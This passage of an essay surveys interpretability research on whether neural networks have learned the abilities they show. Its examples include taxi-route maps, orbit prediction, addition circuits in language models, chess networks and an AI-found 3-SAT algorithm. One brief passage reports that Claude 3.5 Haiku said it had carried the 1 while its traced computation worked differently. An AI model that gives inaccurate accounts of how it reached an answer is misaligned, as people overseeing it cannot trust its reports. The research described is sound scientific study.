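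The routes implied an impossible city because the network stores its map in superposition. Most of the variation among 4,516 intersection directions fits into 244 dimensions, and the angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour averages 48 degrees. At that angle, a signal of strength 1 for one intersection also produces a reading of about 0.67 for the other. If the signal for the true position weakens and noise builds up, a wrong intersection can give the highest reading, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but impossible where the taxi is. Many of these errors are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions.

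The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such situations made up only 0.1 percent of the total in ordinary rides but 5.4 percent in the test with randomly chosen destinations. Forced detours also led to such situations, because the move the network ranks lowest usually points away from the destination.

If the network makes errors because it loses track of its location, supplying the correct location should reduce them. Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the correct intersection after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, which removed about two thirds of the faulty rides. Success on their version of the detour test rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent, and the same-state score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of location therefore causes some of the network's errors, but on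 these two harder tests the correction removed only about a quarter and a third of the shortfall, respectively.

Their criticism of the same-state test is more decisive. They examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the activations indicated the correct shared intersection after both routes. The failures came later, as the taxi continued into difficult areas, so they were poor evidence that the network had misrepresented where the routes ended.

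Both sides agree that the network can continue ordinary rides with legal turns and that it can't be relied on after many detours. They disagree about whether it has learned the map. Vafa and colleagues judge whether a network has recovered the map by its outputs, so a network with a perfect map that sometimes loses its place doesn't qualify. Beckmann and colleagues say the network has learned the map, meaning that it represents the intersections and streets and uses those representations to choose its turns. In the older vocabulary, the first claim is about performance and the second about part of the network's competence. Both claims can be true, because a network can represent the map accurately and still lose track of its position.

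A taxi company deciding whether to use the network would therefore reach the same decision after reading either paper, but a developer trying to improve it would reach different ones. If the map were missing, the network would have to relearn Manhattan's streets from better data. Since the map is there, training on long rides far from the destination may be enough.

The more favorable reassessment also doesn't apply to every taxi network. In the one trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 percent of intersections with 90 percent accuracy, and their probe found the correct next intersection in 23.5 percent of cases. For this network, the original conclusion looks right on either definition. Yet despite its poorer map, this network found the shortest route 97 percent of the time.

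### Orbits without gravitation

Someone who predicts the planets' positions correctly might be using Newton's law of gravitation or only the shapes of past orbits, which Kepler described accurately decades before Newton explained them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make a related distinction between a model that tracks the changing state of its world and one that has found a principle behind many facts.

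Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for such a principle in a network trained on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. The network predicted the planets' positions accurately. The researchers then trained it a little further to give the force acting on a planet. If its predictions had rested on the law of gravitation, it should have learned this task easily and given forces that obey

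*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Instead, a program that searched for the formula behind the network's answers found expressions that made no physical sense, and it found different ones for different groups of solar systems.

The study also gave Othello networks further training in drawing the board. The boards they drew were often wrong but allowed the same next moves as the true board. Such networks may still represent more than which moves are legal. The taxi network, for example, represents intersections with the same legal turns by similar directions, but Beckmann and colleagues could still tell nearly all of the intersections apart.

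The orbit result has a similar limit. It shows that the law did not guide what the network learned next, but the network may still represent motion accurately in terms that nobody has tried, as Othello-GPT represented the board in terms of "mine" and "yours". Either way, we can credit the network with predicting orbits in systems like those it trained on. Its accuracy there gives little reason to credit it with calculating forces, or with predicting the path of a spacecraft that fires its engines, until someone tests it on those tasks.

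### The same picture from different insides

In the taxi and orbit cases, the right additional test revealed a difference in behaviour. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose outputs barely differ. Each network takes the position of a point in a picture and returns its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose images they liked and a program produced variations on the networks behind them. One of these draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained another network to draw practically the same skull, using the usual method of reducing error.

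Kumar and colleagues then changed individual weights to see how the picture changed. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight could open and close the skull's mouth, and changing another could make an eye wink, while the rest of the face stayed intact. In the conventionally trained network, similar changes distorted the face in ways that did not correspond to its parts. They call this network's internal organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles related things, such as the two sides of a symmetrical face, separately, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent of it.

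In NETtalk, by contrast, networks with different weights grouped sounds in nearly the same way. The skull example is also closer than most real cases to Block's thought experiment, since a tester could check every point in the picture and find almost no difference between the two networks' outputs. If the ability is drawing this skull, both networks have it, and looking inside them gives no reason to withdraw the credit.

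Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models also have fractured and entangled representations, and that this makes it harder for them to generalize, create new things and keep learning. For large models this is a hypothesis, because the comparison covers only a few small networks that each draw one picture, and the Picbreeder networks came from a search in which people kept choosing images that led to interesting new ones. Still, the skull networks were equally good at the task but responded very differently to adjustment, so testing a finished network's outputs can't show whether it can be adjusted without spoiling what it already does. A developer who says that a model can do a task is usually counting on that too, and has to test it separately by making the changes and checking what else they affect.

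## Addition in language models

Anyone can check a neural network's sums without looking inside it, so researchers have had little to disagree about over how often networks add correctly. But their accounts of how networks add have changed several times since 2023.

### Numbers as angles

The first detailed account concerned a small network that only did addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on addition modulo 113, in which the numbers run from 0 to 112 and counting past 112 starts again at 0. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums and soon got all of these right, but it still failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

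The score on unseen sums ruled out a table of memorised answers, so by then the behavioural evidence was enough to credit the network with the ability. Nanda and colleagues then worked out the method. The network codes each number as an angle, storing the angle's cosine and sine. If *w* is the angle between one number and the next, it can add *a* and *b* with two identities from school trigonometry:

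cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

On an ordinary clock, for example, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees (cosine 0.5, sine −0.87) and 3 is at 90 degrees (cosine 0, sine 1). For 10 + 3, the identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, which is the position of 1 on the clock. The network then gives every possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.

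With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only 3.2 degrees apart and the two answers next to the right one score 0.998, so a little noise could produce a wrong answer. The network avoids this by using five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Consecutive numbers are 14 places apart on one circle and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart on the other four. The table shows the scores if all five circles count equally.

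| Possible answer | 14 places | 35 places | 41 places | 42 places | 52 places | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Wrong by 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| Wrong by 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

An answer that is wrong by 8 lies almost at the same point as the right answer on the first circle, but nearly opposite it on the second.

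A formula containing only these cosine scores accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's outputs. The predictions improved when Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies in the outputs. When they removed the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the five cosines and sines, the network did worse than random guessing.

They also measured how well the network did at each stage of training using only those five frequencies. This score began to improve thousands of passes before accuracy on unseen sums did, so the general method was already forming while the network still relied on memorised answers. A tester at that stage would have been right to say that the network couldn't reliably add new numbers, but wrong to conclude that it had learned nothing general. However, the measure depended on knowing which frequencies the finished network would use, and they could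 not use it to predict when accuracy on unseen sums would jump.

### The same sums by another method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some used a different method. The clock method has to multiply values from one number by values from the other. A network can do this with attention, which language models use to pass information between positions in a text. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention in one network so that it couldn't adjust to the input, that network learned to use midpoints instead.

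On an ordinary clock, with 12 at 0 degrees, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies at 15 degrees, half the angle of 1, which is the answer to 10 + 3. Other pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The midpoint between 11 and 2 is also at 15 degrees, and the midpoint between 6 and 7 is on the opposite side of the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint. The method is called "pizza" because the regions around the lines look like slices.

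Unlike the clock method, the pizza method works poorly when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. No two of 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite have midpoints close to the centre, where the lines are hard to tell apart. The pizza formula multiplies the clock score by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which is close to zero for such pairs. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle, this formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with about 75 percent for the clock formula. With one circle the network got only 32.8 percent of sums right, and it failed completely at certain differences between the two numbers. With three circles it got 91.4 percent right, because numbers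 that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another.

The two methods may still follow the same general procedure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4 is 7. In both kinds of network, each group of units narrows the answer to numbers at roughly equal intervals, and the network outputs the number that the groups have in common. Whether there are two algorithms or one therefore depends on how much detail the description includes, and the more detailed description is needed to predict which sums a network is likely to get wrong.

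### Four accounts of general language models

General language models learn to add from ordinary text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four of them: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They copied activations from one problem into another to find the components that matter for arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, these components accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance, as measured by the score of the right answer. About 200 units in each of the last 16 layers were mainly responsible for producing that answer.

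Nikankin and colleagues classified 91 percent of these units as heuristics, or rules of thumb. Each responds to a pattern in the numbers, and many directly raise the scores of answers that fit. In 226 − 68, for instance, one unit responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all answers in that range. When the researchers switched off all the units for one kind of rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points from 95 percent, and fell less on other problems. The loss was only partial because each problem fits several rules. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant units per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. The researchers concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised table.

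*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, arrange numbers in a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. If ten steps make one turn, numbers with the same last digit lie directly above one another, and the height gives the rough size. The full description needs nine values, one for height and a cosine and sine for each of four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add 36 and 59 on the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 0.6 of a turn plus 0.9 makes 1.5 turns, which is the same position as 0.5, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, 0.36 of a turn plus 0.59 makes 0.95, which represents 95.

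To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with a different first number, then inserted the nine-value description of the original number. At the best layer, this raised the original answer's score 86 percent as much as inserting the complete activation did. A smooth curve with a similar number of terms raised it only 37 percent as much. GPT-J got 80 percent of the problems right when they held all but about 1 percent of its units at their average activity. Replacing the inputs to the remaining units with formulas based on the helix kept about three quarters of that performance. But they could not find the step where the model multiplies cosines and sines. The helix for the answer also explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

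They also offered a reason for GPT-J to use circles. Small errors in position are enough to spoil an answer on a line, whereas combining several circles can correct such errors. A straight line accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation in GPT-J's number codes, but adding along that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20 percent of sums up to 100. GPT-J got more than 80 percent of them right.

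Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59. Queloz and Beckmann describe two parallel paths. One estimates that the answer is near 92, and the other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. Together they give 95, though Claude's explanation when asked was that it had carried the 1. The features for "6 + 9" also became active in other kinds of text, including a journal citation where the model calculated the publication year from the volume number. When the researchers replaced them with the features for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The tracing used a substitute network that reproduced Claude's internal activity with an average error of about 22 percent, so this account is approximate.

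*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found a similar division of labour in a range of other models, with a separate group of units for each digit of the answer. Changing the group for the last digit changed only that digit.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes the most compact mechanism found so far. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model treats August as 8, calculates 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers, even though it represents the months in a loop of 12 and could have moved six places around it. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied activations from a question about months into a sum, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than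 60 percent of the time.

The model uses the same 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the layer's units, for plain sums and for calculations with months, weekdays and hours. Removing them reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 percent, while removing all the other units of this kind in the layer reduced it only to 86 percent. The rest of the network still had to bring the two numbers together and turn the result into a word or numeral, so these results don't show that the 28 units can add by themselves.

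### One process or several?

We can't use the percentages in these studies to rank the accounts, because they measure different things: the score of the right answer, the effect of restoring one number, and accuracy after damage to a single layer. Differences between the models don't fully explain why the accounts differ, since the first two studies both include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from describing the same activity in different ways. A unit that depends on the circle of ten responds to every tenth number, so its activity looks like a rule about last digits, while one that depends on the circle of two appears to follow a rule about odd and even numbers. Rules about ranges, such as 150 to 180, and Claude's estimate of "near 92" correspond to the height of the helix or its longest circle. The match is incomplete. Nikankin and colleagues argued that periodic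 codes are only part of a larger mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix explained integer division and some other tasks less well than addition.

Researchers still disagree about how the rules fit together. Nikankin and colleagues describe them as independent, each adding a little to the right answer. But Feucht and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the units for each circle work together. For 18 + 4, the units' outputs point in different directions, and their sum points to the position of 22 on that circle. They also found that, in questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 units read the two inputs separately and multiply the results. This may be the kind of multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for in GPT-J but did not find. At least in this layer, the units are more organised than the word "bag" suggests.

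In Kantamneni and Tegmark's test of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Llama3.1-8B got 98 percent right and GPT-J got 80.5 percent. Someone who required 95 percent accuracy would credit Llama3.1-8B, but not GPT-J, with the ability to do these sums, and the later research on the models' internal representations gives no reason to reverse either decision.

### Crude rules in a sound procedure

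The Claude example shows why it is a mistake to dismiss a model for using crude rules, which Queloz and Beckmann call the heuristic exclusion fallacy. Neither of Claude's rules gives the sum on its own. "Near 92" suggests a wrong answer, and "ends in 5" fits one number in ten. But any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate is never off by more than four and the last digit is always right, the two rules together always give the correct sum.

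People's methods of addition also have crude parts. A pupil who adds 36 and 59 on paper recalls that 6 + 9 is 15, and nobody takes this as evidence that the pupil can't add.

The opposing view is that a bag of heuristics is not arithmetic, however accurate its answers. Addition applies to all numbers, and carrying digits works for numbers of any length, while a collection of heuristics works only where training supplied enough of them. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the imperfect accuracy of Llama3-8B with the reliability of a genuine algorithm, and they suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to model design and training.

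If this view is right, models should fail on sums outside the range they trained on. The network of Nanda and colleagues is a partial counterexample, since 70 percent of the sums it solved were absent from its training data, but it cannot take 113 as an input at all. For general models, the evidence mostly supports the prediction. All three models in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study did worse with larger numbers, even below 100. GPT-J's representation of numbers also changes abruptly at 100, so a procedure that works on two-digit numbers may not work on three-digit ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. All of these divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, and the model must represent the hundreds in some other way. This is consistent with Feucht and colleagues' finding that an extra 100 sometimes appeared when they copied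 a month calculation into a sum.

Llama-3.1-8B reads any number up to 999 as a single token but splits longer numbers into several, so the circuits described so far wouldn't be enough to add two seven-digit numbers. As the opposing view holds, good scores on short sums don't justify the unqualified claim that a model can add. But the model may still be adding when it works out 36 + 59. Many people can add two-digit numbers in their heads but need paper for seven-digit ones, and a model that writes out its working can also divide a long sum into short ones. A claim that a model can add should state the range of numbers and the conditions, including whether the model may write out steps.

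### Knowing which sums will fail

GPT-J got 80.5 percent of the additions right, and its errors followed a pattern. When its wrong answer was a number, that number was exactly 10 too low in 45.7 percent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 percent. Failure to carry doesn't explain this pattern, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. They also found that the scores the model gives to possible answers rise and fall every ten numbers, so an answer with the right last digit and the wrong tens digit scores well. The scores also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which explains why answers that are too low are more common. The model's answers were enough to reveal the pattern and rule out the first explanation, but the better explanation came from examining how the model produces them.

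Knowing how a model computes an answer can also help locate a fault. When Llama-3.1-8B wrongly answered questions such as "what month is twenty months after October?", Feucht and colleagues copied its activations from those questions into plain addition problems. In 63 percent of these tests, the model then gave the correct total, which is 30 in this example because October is month 10. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. More training on addition would do little to fix such errors, though knowing this doesn't help a user who only needs the name of the month.

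These methods do not yet predict every failure. Nikankin and colleagues expected the problems that Llama3-8B got wrong to have fewer relevant units than the ones it got right, but they had more. In total, the units did support the right answer slightly less on the failed problems, but this average difference between two groups of 50 problems is too weak for a user to judge from it whether to trust a particular answer.

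Much stronger assurance is possible for small networks. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a network to add numbers of several digits and verified its whole algorithm and circuit, including rare cases that random tests can easily miss. In 55,555 + 44,445, for example, the first carry sets off another at every later digit. If all the digits are random, only about one five-digit sum in 22,000 has a chain of carries that long, so a test of 1,000 sums has roughly a 4 percent chance of including one.

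A careful tester would include sums with long carries without looking inside the network. The pizza network's difficult sums, however, are those whose two numbers lie nearly opposite each other on its circles. Knowing school addition would not lead a tester to try these sums, and the circles differ from one network to another.

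## Chess and mathematical proof

As with addition, we can judge whether a program can win at chess or prove theorems without looking inside it. The rules of chess determine who has won, and another program can check a formal proof. But people already know how to add, whereas the best chess programs play better than any person, and in 2026 AI models settled mathematical questions that specialists had failed to answer for years. There may be no familiar terms in which to explain their methods.

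### A text model that played chess

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model designed to write English text, and users soon found that it could play chess. Carlini (2023) tested it in *Playing chess with large language models*. Each prompt contained a heading that named two world-class players, followed by the game's moves so far in standard notation, and Carlini took the text the model predicted next as its move.

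Memorised games could explain only the model's first few moves. Carlini played the model in a few dozen games that reached positions never seen online, and it still played well. It also made at least a few thousand moves without an illegal one, which required, for example, never leaving its own king open to capture. Carlini inferred that the model tracked the board in its activations, but did not examine them.

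The next test used puzzles from the chess website Lichess, which rates each puzzle by how often people solve it. The puzzles show only a position, but the model played well only when it had the whole game, so Carlini matched several thousand puzzles with the games they came from. A puzzle counted as solved only if the model got every move right. The model solved one very hard puzzle, rated 2600, but failed some trivial ones, including one where it only had to push a pawn.

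Carlini then used a program to find other legal games that reached the same positions. These games were absurd, with a player giving away a queen for nothing, for instance. The model solved only about half as many puzzles when given these games. Carlini suggested that the strange moves may have led the model to predict the play of weak players, or may have made it lose track of the board. Carlini counted illegal and incorrect moves together as failures. Counting them separately might have helped to decide between the two explanations, because a model imitating weak players should choose poor but mostly legal moves.

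The model also copied a joke response to the Bongcloud, a very bad opening in which White moves the king out on the second move. The model moved its own king out, which was one of the worst replies available. People rarely play the Bongcloud seriously, and their opponents often return the joke, so this was a likely continuation of the text. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, trying to win was not the best explanation of that move.

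These tests established, without looking inside the model, that it could play sound chess in new positions, that its play depended on a plausible record of the game, and that it was predicting games instead of trying to win them. In 2023, Mathieu Acher measured the model's strength by having it play hundreds of games against chess engines, and estimated its rating at about 1750, the level of a good club player. It made an illegal move in 16 percent of the games, so the model's clean record in Carlini's tests did not hold in general.

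Probes later gave some support to Carlini's first explanation. In 2024 Adam Karvonen trained small language models on records of chess games and found that they represented both the board and the skill of the players. Adding a vector for high skill to a model's activations raised its win rate by a factor of up to 2.6. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is a different and much larger model, but Karvonen's result makes it more plausible that a text model adjusts its play to the apparent skill of the players in the game record.

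### Looking ahead

Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine stronger than any human player, combines a neural network that suggests moves with a search program that tries out many continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network receives a position and gives a probability for every legal move in a single pass. Even without search, it has a rating above 2600 on Lichess. They wanted to know whether the network works out future moves internally or only recognises promising patterns.

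They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move. They removed those that a weaker version of the network could solve, since simple patterns might be enough to solve them. Of the rest, they kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved. In one of these, White's first move makes sense only to a player who has seen the third move. White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4.

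The network has a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can look for a future move on the squares it involves. Jenner and colleagues altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the winning move lost its point. They then ran the network on the original position but copied in the activations for one square from the altered one. They measured the effect on the log odds of the winning move,

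log odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the probability the network gives that move. Copying the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average in layer 10. That is enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most sensitive other square in each puzzle gave an average reduction of only 0.55, which would lower 50 percent to 37 percent.

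They also found a component in layer 12 that often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first, where the network needs it to choose a move. Setting this connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million of its kind, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent when they trained it on an untrained network. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this work and found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play.

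This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in the difficult puzzles it solves. Jenner and colleagues did not claim that it looks ahead in every position, and they favoured positions where it would when selecting puzzles. Leela's games had already shown how well it plays, and the finding did not change anyone's view of that.

The network misses some short checkmates, so it would also have been a mistake to infer from its look-ahead that it finds them all. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move and the final output did not. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Nearly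 half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate.

The look-ahead was working in these positions too. Probes could read the third move from the activations with up to 79 percent accuracy, and cutting the connection in layer 12 made the right move less likely. But 87 percent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution in the last layers. When they changed the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, its score rose from 88.6 to about 92.4 percent, although it failed 129 that it had solved before.

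Queloz and Beckmann had listed the possibility that a sound mechanism is present but outweighed by others. A network can look ahead and still miss a checkmate, so the miss doesn't show that it failed to look ahead. Even after finding the look-ahead, one still has to count the network's answers to predict how often it will play the move.

### Concepts that people lack

Jenner and colleagues knew what to look for because human players also look ahead. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for ideas that people might not have. They studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games, and became stronger than any person.

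Schut and colleagues took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred in a position and compared it with inferior lines that the search had also examined. They assumed that some concept explained the preference and that a direction in the network's activations represented it. In the simplest case, they looked for the vector *v* with the smallest total size of entries, |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + …, such that

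*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*,

where *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations after *t* moves of the preferred and the inferior line. The concept is thus something the preferred line has at least as much of all the way along.

This produced many candidates, including some that people already knew and some that applied to only one position. To select the useful ones, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, which removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 percent of the remainder because activations from AlphaZero's games did not consistently reconstruct those concepts better than activations from human games did.

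Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, took part in the final test. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study (percent) | Correct after study (percent) |
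|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 33 | 58 |
| 3 | 25 | 42 |
| 4 | 38 | 44 |

The test used few puzzles. With four per concept, the percentages correspond to 13 right answers out of 52 before the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's lines and 24 out of 52 afterwards. No comparison group practised without those lines, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The improvement is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the grandmasters learned the concepts.

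One example suggests what the grandmasters may have learned. In a position where a grandmaster developed a bishop directly to e3, AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened the position around Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept found AlphaZero's plan in none of four puzzles before study and in two of four afterwards. Another concept involved giving up material for space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying this concept but rejected it in another puzzle afterwards.

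Schut and colleagues gave some evidence that people can learn part of what AlphaZero knows. They selected concepts that a program could be taught, so their results provide little evidence about whether people could learn the rest. They also noted that their method could miss concepts that no single direction represents.

The philosopher Boge describes the difficulty in general terms in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around it, and researchers now use its name for networks that rely on shortcuts. In Boge's Actually Smart Hans Problem, a network succeeds because it has found features that hold well beyond its training data, but no human has a concept for them. Boge calls the network's internal structures functional concept proxies rather than concepts,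 because they provide abilities like those that concepts give people but can fail in ways that concepts would not.

Boge's examples include AlphaFold2, which predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. In a 2020 competition it outperformed about 100 other methods, and in two thirds of the test cases its predictions were as accurate as laboratory measurements. But a staff member of Foldit, a protein-folding game, said that AlphaFold2 had improved prediction without directly improving anyone's understanding of how sequence relates to structure.

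If we had to describe a network's representations in human terms before crediting it with an ability, we could credit networks that use features we already know, but not those that succeed by using features we have never thought of. We would then fail to recognize the abilities in which networks most exceed us. It would also follow, implausibly, that AlphaZero only gradually gained the ability to win at chess, as grandmasters learned to describe its ideas.

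A defender of the rule could reply that Clever Hans and Actually Smart Hans look alike from outside. Both give right answers on the available data, and people can't name the feature responsible in either case. This is a serious problem for a network that predicts disease from scans at one hospital. Scans from other hospitals would help to tell the two apart, because a shortcut tied to the first hospital's equipment should fail there. For chess and protein structures, new opponents and new laboratory measurements already provide an outside check. When people can't name the feature a network relies on, they have less idea of where it will stop working, and even a long record of wins can hide a weakness, as the defeats of some strong Go programs have shown. These are reasons to keep testing and to state which conditions the claim covers, but not to deny that AlphaZero can win at chess.

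### An algorithm that nobody can test by running it

In mathematics, the outside standard is proof. One of the most surprising proofs of 2026 concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. There are 2^*n* settings, so trying them all becomes impossible as *n* grows. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(*δn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *δ* greater than zero. Hundreds of later results assumed the hypothesis.

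On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. The algorithm that Anthropic's model found takes at most

2^(*O*(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)))

steps, where *O* stands for a constant factor. The exponent still grows, but more slowly than *n*, so for any fixed *δ* it eventually falls below *δn*.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains how the algorithm works. It turns 3-SAT into a very large sum over a network of *K* points, all connected to one another. Each connection carries a string of bits, and each point has a table that gives a number for every combination of strings on its connections. The sum has one term for each way of filling in the strings, and that term is the product of the matching numbers from all the tables. With *S* bits in total, computing the sum directly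 takes about 2^*S* steps.

The algorithm reduces this to 2^(*eS*), with *e* less than 1. It takes the requirement that both ends of a connection have the same string and rewrites it as a sum of simpler terms, some added and some subtracted. Each term takes little computation if one takes the points in a suitable order. The algorithm then merges groups of points and applies the same procedure to the merged network. Each additional level squares *K*, which doubles log *K*, and in the version Majdoddin analyses also divides *e* by √2. So *e* is proportional to 1/√(log *K*), which accounts for the square root in the running time.

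No one could have confirmed this by timing the algorithm. Majdoddin estimates that the proved bound beats the best earlier methods for general 3-SAT only when there are more than 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables. Majdoddin's own improvements lower that figure to about 2^(8.6 × 10^9), but the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. Only a proof can establish the claim, because it is about what happens as *n* grows without limit.

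Anthropic's model produced such a proof, and Lean, a program for checking mathematics, accepted it. According to a Polish report, GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, OpenAI's proof also passed, and both models reached their results on 16 October. Anthropic reported that its model found the core algorithm with no human input.

People then examined the work and built on it without needing to know what had happened in the model's activations. In interviews published in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, said they were helping to organise an independent review. Majdoddin, working with Claude models, broke the algorithm into parts to calculate how much computation it needs. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*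 (Strassle, 2026) used the two refutations to prove a more general theorem about how fast an ordinary computer can imitate one that is allowed to guess. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) treated the hypothesis as false and worked out how researchers could base similar results on a weaker one.

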